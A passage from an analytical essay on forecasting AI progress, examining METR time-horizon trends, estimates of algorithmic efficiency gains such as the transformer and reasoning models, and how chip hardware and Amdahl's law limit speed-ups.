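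Epoch's trend line predicts a score of 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. A single model would have to be more than five months ahead of the trend to score above that range. Smaller jumps could happen without being detectable from any one release.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the time-horizon series. When models become too good for an ordinary benchmark, their scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. METR can put easy tests for old models and hard tests for new ones on one scale because it measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, as Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

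The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps in software development that take one to thirty seconds, 97 were software tasks that take roughly a minute to thirty hours, and seven were AI research problems that take at least eight hours. One of the longer tasks was to match incoming payments and catch duplicates across time zones and currencies. Experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

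METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

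In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the series with a larger suite, called Time Horizon 1.1. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, which is yearly growth of 3.6x, 7x and 17x. These periods overlap, so the growth rates before and after 2024 differ by more than the averages suggest.

METR corrected its calculations that March, as it describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling. Even if the whole cut fell at the end of a two-year trend, an 89-day doubling time would lengthen by only about four days, so the evidence for an acceleration barely changes.

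Individual horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the horizons of leading models as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to well over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in the months before his article could be a statistical artefact.

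This uncertainty casts less doubt on the longer acceleration. The horizon doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and o1, then every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the later doubling time would be just under five months. This rough check ignores the error in o1's horizon, but it suggests that noise in the latest value alone does not explain the faster pace since 2024.

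Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that the rise is close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1. Correcting for it should make the later acceleration look larger, since the gains after o1 were harder.

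### When the tasks run out

A test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some of its tasks, and METR's suite has few tasks long enough for that. METR (2026) says in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for many of the longest tasks are estimated rather than measured.

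Suppose a suite contains five 16-hour tasks and β is 1. On average, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 2.5 of them, a model with a 32-hour horizon 3.3, and a model with a 64-hour horizon 4. If horizons double every four months, the third model is eight months ahead of the first, yet it solves only one or two more tasks, which could easily be luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable for this reason, and METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

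Saturation therefore hides upward breaks, because a model a year ahead of the trend could score almost the same as one exactly on it. Harder tasks fix this only once METR adds them. They can also shift the trend, as they did slightly in Time Horizon 1.1, so a forecaster has to work out how much of an apparent break comes from the new tasks.

METR extended its tests again on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially,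 but models did worse when a task required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Do the horizons describe real work?

Critics of METR's series have mostly attacked its tasks and its figures for how long humans take to complete them. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to show anything substantial about AI's effect on work. METR itself lists several ways the tasks differ from ordinary jobs: a computer scores every task, the task environment rarely changes on its own, and a single mistake seldom causes failure. METR also rated its tasks for what it calls messiness, and no model in that analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

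He also objects to how METR measured human times. It recruited engineers largely through its employees' professional networks and used 286 successful attempts at the 97 software tasks, about three per task. It paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. About a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew from have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

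These are good reasons to distrust a claim that a model can do 12 hours of human work, but they matter less for whether the trend has changed. If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this argument in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by recalculating the series while allowing for error in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

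An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Leaked solutions could also distort the doubling time if newer models have memorised more of them.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours, a quarter of its horizon at 50%. If METR's curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, the model's horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. Marcus also notes that Mythos was close to trend on the broader ECI, and warns that exponential growth seldom lasts, much as a baby that doubles its weight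 in four months does not keep growing at that rate.

As long as β stays constant, all of these horizons double at the same rate, and a break in the trend would be visible at any success threshold. Witkin agrees that METR's 50% and 80% series have improved at similar rates. But β may not stay constant, and some company data suggest that it has changed in real work.

Those data became available only in 2026, when OpenAI and then Google published records of how often AI agents succeed at tasks inside the companies. In November the writer Ramez Naam compared these records with benchmark-based forecasts in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon in real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's series from ECI scores gives horizons 41 times as long for Google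 and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of up to about ten times, because its human completion times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field would often be much quicker.

Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that is right, the acceleration in the benchmarks has not carried over to the work that forecasters care about most.

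OpenAI's own numbers can also be read differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks that take four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's curve through the midpoints of these two groups gives the following rough estimates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
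|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the benchmark trend, but at 80% it hardly changed. Models became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, so success fell less steeply as tasks got longer. Two groups of long tasks are a weak basis for estimating success on tasks of a few minutes, and the near match with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how both sides could be right about the same data. Marcus's objection is also stronger here than against METR's series, because the choice of success threshold changes the trend as well as the level.

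Company records may understate progress. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the models as the models improved. If they now delegate harder or vaguer work of the same length, measured success will rise more slowly than ability. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem but leaves out most of what makes real work difficult.

Neither company's records are enough to determine whether the acceleration of 2024 extended to real research work. OpenAI's first published series started in January 2026, more than a year after reasoning models appeared, so it can't be compared with an earlier rate of progress.

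## Experiments on algorithms: how much progress came from a few breakthroughs

Benchmark records can show that models are improving faster, but they rarely show which change in method was responsible. To help identify it, researchers train an old design and a new one on the same text and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The results so far suggest that a few breakthroughs account for most of the measured progress, although that conclusion depends on extrapolating from very small models.

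### The smooth estimate

The most widely used figure for algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers. For each model they had its size, the amount of training text, the date, and its loss on one of three standard test texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more valuable every year:

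N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Compute is roughly 6ND, so g + h is the growth rate of effective compute due to better methods. These methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Over roughly a decade, that comes to about 22,000x, while training compute itself grew about a millionfold.

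This formula assumes smooth progress. It gives all models from the same month the same bonus, whatever their size, so one large discovery can look like several years of steady improvement. The team tested for a break by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The team also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. Developers adopted new methods while adding compute, so the data could not cleanly separate the two effects.

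### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000x by rebuilding and testing the old methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Their baseline was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. A transformer uses attention, which compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once, so the work can be split across many processors.

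The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. On a small transformer, they reverted one modern component at a time, such as the way the model encodes word order or the rule that adjusts its parameters. Most of these components gave a gain of less than 2x. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Improvements overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies separately measured gains will overstate the total. Including generous estimates from other studies for untested changes, such as better data, raised the gain at this scale to only about 76x.

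The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. As compute grew, loss fell more steeply for transformers than for LSTMs. A transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same slope as a modern one, so the later refinements the team tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360x. The individual gains multiply to give this total, so the shares in the table use logarithms. The transformer's share, for example, is log 352 ÷ log 3,360.

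| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6x | 12% |

Ho's team had credited the transformer with only 7.2x, or about 20% of the total, because their formula counted most of the transformer's growing advantage as an effect of the passage of time.

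The Chinchilla share is probably too high, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated it with the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the calculation gives a gain of a little over 2x. That would lower the Chinchilla share to about 10% and raise the transformer's to about 78%, since the experiments determine only the combined gain from the two.

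The share for everything else may be too low. Most of it comes from mixture of experts, a design that splits part of a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The table counts this as a constant 2x gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one estimating a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both find that the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ too much to settle the number, but they suggest that mixture of experts belongs with the large breakthroughs.

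### Why a gain can grow with compute

Suppose the loss above its floor follows L = a₁C^(−α₁) for the old method and L = a₂C^(−α₂) for the new one. A developer trains a model with the new method and compute C. To match it, the old method needs some larger amount of compute, C₁:

a₁C₁^(−α₁) = a₂C^(−α₂)

Solving for C₁ gives

C₁ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁)

The compute-equivalent gain is C₁ divided by C:

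gain = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

C drops out only if the two exponents are equal. If α₂ is larger than α₁, the gain grows with compute, even if nobody improves the new method further.

Gundlach and colleagues found a₁ = 39.7 and α₁ = 0.067 for LSTMs, and a₂ = 74.9 and α₂ = 0.089 for transformers with 2017-style components. These values make the exponent on C about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

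| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need to match it |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6x as much |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 29x |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 130x |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1,400x |

The last value is close to the product of the team's first two gains, roughly 1,300x. But it is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but only weak evidence of its exact size at the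 frontier.

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. At that rate, the formula implies that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 1.6x a year without any new discovery. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. In the study's calculations, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

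The transformer therefore brought an immediate advantage that also grew with scale. The study estimates this advantage at about 77x at 2017 levels of compute, and it increased as developers used more.

A stall in spending could then slow algorithmic progress too. From an earlier version of the experiments, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but would have doubled every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The slower pace is 1.9x a year, compared with the 3x assumed earlier. If spending stopped growing and hardware continued to improve by 1.5x a year, effective compute after four years would be about 2.5 years behind the old trend, rather than the 1.8 years implied by 3x.

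This calculation assumes that researchers would keep looking for the same kinds of methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that help at a fixed scale. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may make different algorithms worthwhile, so past gains are a poor guide to how many remain. These points make the effect of a compute stall more uncertain, but they give no reason to expect algorithmic progress to continue unchanged.

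### Which advances need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the same idea on individual methods. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at different scales, and compute-dependent if it helps small models little, or even hurts them, but greatly helps bigger ones.

The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each and measured how many steps a modified model needed to match the ordinary one. The compute-independent changes were layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order. The compute-dependent changes were two more efficient forms of attention. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing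 part of the calculation.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, with a faster implementation of attention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The two forms of attention that use fewer resources made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one only slightly less so, as the team expected. But the gains labeled compute-independent shrank by a fifth to a half when the model roughly doubled in size, which hardly fits the label. The larger model's results in the two lowest rows also conflict with the paper's definition of a gain, because both forms of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1x. The experiment shows that a method's value can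 change with scale, but two model sizes are too few to show how the trend continues.

Sanderson and colleagues' main example of progress under hardware limits is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained while US export controls restricted its access to advanced chips. Training took 2.8 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on the better H100 and performed about the same or worse. The team concludes that language models could keep improving even if compute stopped growing.

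The elevenfold difference is not a clean measurement of better algorithms, because the two models differed in chips, data and many details of training. Some observers also doubt DeepSeek's figures. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, whose compute the comparison leaves out. The team itself classifies DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design as compute-dependent, and a training run of 2.8 million hours is still very large. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with fewer chips can catch up with an existing model, but it does not show whether the best models could keep advancing on a fixed amount of compute.

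### Reasoning models: a jump and perhaps a new slope

Reasoning models are the most recent candidate for a break in the trend. Before them, developers mainly improved a model by training it on more text, then adjusted its behaviour in a shorter second stage. For a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes the model more likely to write chains of steps that end in a correct answer. The model can also use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain.

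Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training by asking how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without that training, would have needed to match o1, its likely successor. It fitted an S-curve linking pre-training compute to benchmark scores for earlier GPT models, then used the curve to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, this was about 9x GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning stage itself probably added less than 20% to training compute.

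Part of this gain requires extra compute each time someone uses the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch's researchers compared the two modes. They attribute about half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to longer thinking, or roughly 3x each. But extended thinking made the model generate 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Even without it, the model generated two to three times as many as its predecessor. A compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it understates how much compute reasoning models need.

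The benefit also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, and gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics improved much more, probably because a computer can check the answers and developers worked hard on that area.

If effective compute grows at the illustrative rate of 15x a year, a 10x gain equals about ten months of progress. That is close to the nine-month lead reasoning models had when they entered the ECI record in 2024. Both figures are rough, so the match may be partly luck, but it supports the idea that reasoning training began with a jump.

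A jump does not explain why reasoning models then improved more than twice as fast as other models. One possible explanation is that developers started with very little compute for the new stage and could increase it quickly. *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, The Decoder's report on another Epoch AI analysis, warns that once reasoning training takes up a large share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. The faster slope would then be temporary. The ECI showed no clear slowdown by September 2026, even though the later stages of training had by then started to use at least as much compute as pre-training. The limit may take longer to appear in the scores, or other improvements may have taken over.

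Reasoning training may also work better in larger models, which would make the change in slope last longer. Reinforcement learning can reward a model only when it succeeds, and small models may almost never solve a hard problem. Forethought cites work in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But no one has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute, the way Gundlach's team did for the transformer, so there is better evidence for the jump than for a permanent new slope.

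### Why estimates of the recent rate disagree

Estimates of recent algorithmic progress range from about 1.3x to 60x a year. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of progress.

One 2025 estimate, among several that Epoch AI lists, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across model families. This includes some of the gains from post-training. Other ways of analysing the data gave 10x and 20x. *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives its author's best guess for all training, which is around 10x a year with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

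The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The paper tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a fixed capability score. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction in compute across capability levels is 16x a year, and a weighted average that relies on the author's judgement is 60x. The author expects about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

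This rate describes how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, which is often easier than reaching a new one. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first. Readers of the full MIRI analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, also objected that developers may tailor newer models to the benchmarks and that test questions increasingly leak into training data, both of which would inflate the rate.

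The researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a much lower figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. This figure excludes better data and hardware-specific improvements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has guessed that overall efficiency improves by about 4x a year, but Byrnes suspects that this estimate involves double counting. For example, suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, someone might count this as a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, even though the extra chips are already counted in the company's compute.

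Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that the fall could combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from fitting the software to the hardware and 8x from better data. The breakdown is a guess, and he stresses that he has no experience of training language models. Still, it shows how training costs can halve every nine months while the core algorithms improve much more slowly.

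A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. It also argues that public model families show a gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without distillation or artificially generated data. This challenges Byrnes's low figure, although better selection of ordinary text could account for part of the gain.

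| Estimate | Rate a year | What gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | Reaching a given loss through pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Reaching a given loss with known algorithms instead of an LSTM, as compute grows |
| Epoch AI, estimate from 2025 | 6x | Reaching a given capability, with some later training included |
| MIRI | 16x–60x | Matching a capability that another model has already reached |
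| Byrnes | about 1.3x | Running the core learning process, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla |

Even studies of the same quantity depend on uncertain assumptions. Ho's 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, the effect of better methods can be mistaken for the effect of more compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill calculated, according to Epoch AI, that this could have made the estimated growth up to nine times too fast. The problem may be serious, because *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability differed by up to 61x between developers, while shared algorithmic progress raised efficiency by 7.5x over the period it covers. Ho and Whitfill now argue, in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*,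 that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

Which rate to use depends on the question. The catch-up rate helps predict when smaller developers will reach a known dangerous capability, perhaps using too little compute to meet a legal threshold. Using it to forecast the best models would exaggerate their progress. Byrnes's rate is a better starting point for estimating how much the core algorithms might improve without more compute or better data, but it leaves out much of what makes newer models better.

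### From discovery to effect

A breakthrough may go unnoticed because it does nothing in a small test. Chinchilla's recipe is an example. The formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives it an advantage over Kaplan's recipe of almost exactly 1.0x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is no gain, with either the original or the corrected constants. A team that tested the two recipes at that scale would have seen no reason to switch. At 10²² FLOP, the gain is between 2x and 4x, enough to save more than half the compute of a training run. Developers followed Kaplan's advice for about two years before Hoffmann and colleagues showed it was wrong.

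Small tests can also overstate how well an idea works. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI. Forethought cites a study in which filtering training data helps when compute is low but eventually hurts as compute grows. Developers therefore have to confirm promising results in larger, more expensive runs, and most proposed breakthroughs that outsiders hear about have not reached that stage.

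More compute also makes some discoveries easier. If a new method is ten times better at a given scale, even a clumsy first version may beat a carefully tuned old one. Forethought argues that nobody could have overlooked the transformer indefinitely, because its advantage would have kept growing with compute until even a poor implementation revealed it. Rapid growth in compute may therefore raise both the chance of a breakthrough and its size.

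A method that works at scale still has to run efficiently on available chips. Researchers described mixture of experts in 1991, and a 2017 study used it in language models. Its success in very large models depended on later work to spread the experts over many processors and keep them all busy. Some improvements consist entirely of this kind of engineering. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation to move less data within a chip, without changing the result. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. The number of training steps stayed the same, so its compute-equivalent gain was 1.0x, and a forecaster who tracks only FLOP would miss the improvement.

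Adoption can also be slow when an algorithm's benefit appears outside training. Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, made one part of text generation about 12 times faster but was no better than ordinary attention for training models. Developers were slow to adopt it at first. The speedup became more valuable as models grew and people used them more, and developers later built multi-query attention into models such as Google's PaLM.

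Secrecy can hide the delay from outsiders, because a company may use a new method for months before releasing a model and may never publish the method. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes from the large differences between developers that part of the efficiency gain is proprietary and may spread more slowly than people often assume. A breakthrough at one company could then appear in public data first as a single unusually good model, and only later as a change in the field's trend.

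## Hardware measurements: what new chips could and could not change

Computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5x a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. Spending and algorithms have each contributed more to the recent progress of language models than this growth has, so a new chip has to be far better than existing ones to change the overall trend. A device can be a hundred times faster than existing chips at its main task and still advance progress by only a few months, because that task is only part of the work.

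Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* splits the compute in a training run into four factors:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is how many operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, usually between 30% and 75%. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic has risen by 36% a year, according to Epoch AI, while training compute has grown about 4x a year. Most of the difference comes from buying more chips. Training runs already last for months, so developers can't gain much by making them longer.

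### Where the speed of chips came from

A single Nvidia chip could perform about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 and 20,000 trillion in 2024. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, splits this 5,000-fold gain into five parts in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). His rounded figures multiply to 4,800x, and the shares in the table are calculated using logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Gain over 12 years | Share of the log gain |
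|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32x | 41% |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5x | 30% |
| Smaller transistors and other manufacturing advances | 3x | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero (sparsity) | 2x | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2x | 8% |

Computers store each number as a string of bits. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies 32-bit numbers, and shorter numbers also take up less memory. They cause more rounding error, but neural networks tolerate this better than most software does.

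The second gain came largely from specialised matrix units. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication of matrices, which are large grids of numbers. On older chips, an instruction might trigger only one multiplication and one addition, and fetching and decoding it took about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. By Dally's figures, this overhead falls to about a fifth of the total energy with a matrix instruction, because each one does much more arithmetic.

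These improvements arrived in steps. Nvidia added matrix units with the V100 in 2017, support for 8-bit floating-point numbers with the H100 in 2022 and support for 4-bit ones with the B200 in 2024. In Epoch AI's chip data, the V100 multiplies 16-bit matrices almost six times as fast as the P100, which came out 14 months earlier. At 36% a year, that gain would have taken more than five years. Subtracting the 14 months between the chips gives a jump of about four and a half years by AI Impacts' method. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which could not use the new units, became only about 1.5x faster.

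Shorter numbers can't provide many more steps like these, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and two more would leave a single bit. Dally expected another 10x in energy efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement combined. Energy efficiency had risen 1,250x in 12 years, or about 1.8x a year, and another 10x would sustain that pace for about four years.

### Memory, links and larger clusters

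Chipmakers usually advertise a chip's speed in its shortest number format, which can exaggerate the gain from a new chip for developers who need longer formats. The table compares Nvidia's Blackwell chips of 2024 with Rubin, which Nvidia lists as in full production. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications. One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second.

| Per chip | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain |
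|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic for training | 10 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s | 3.5x |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4x |
| Links to other chips in the rack | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.7x |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 4 PFLOP/s | 1.6x |

Chipmakers can also lower a chip's specifications after announcing them. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, about 15% more than Nvidia now lists.

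Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that bandwidth had doubled every four years, while arithmetic speed had doubled every 2.3. Also in 2023, Asterisk used a similarly slow trend for a pessimistic scenario in which memory would limit the growth of training compute to 3x by 2030.

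Bandwidth has since grown much faster than that scenario assumed, from 3.3 TB/s on the H100 to 19.2 TB/s on Rubin, almost sixfold in about four years. Leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips in layers and connects them to the processor through very wide data paths. Part of the rise comes from bigger packages. The B200, for example, joins two processors, each as large as a factory can print.

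Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total is growing 4.1x a year. Bandwidth per chip is growing much more slowly, so most of the increase comes from the growing number of chips.

Utilisation tends to fall as a training run spreads over more racks, because chips spend more time waiting for data from other racks. Each chip in a Rubin rack can exchange data with the other 71 at 3 TB/s, but its network connection beyond the rack carries only 0.45 TB/s.

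Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. At 40% utilisation, these could do as much arithmetic as Chinchilla's training run in about 35 minutes with 8-bit numbers, or two and a half hours with 16-bit numbers.

### How a 100x device becomes a 3.3x speed-up

Suppose a new device speeds up only one part of a job. If that part takes a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

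overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that a device doesn't accelerate limits the overall speed-up. If matrix arithmetic takes 70% of the time and a device makes it 100x faster, the job takes 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307 of its old time, a speed-up of about 3.3x. A 100-day training run would shrink to 31 days, with less than one day spent on matrix arithmetic.

| Share of time in matrix arithmetic | Device 10x faster | Device 100x faster | Infinitely fast device |
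|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 70% | 2.7x | 3.3x | 3.3x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

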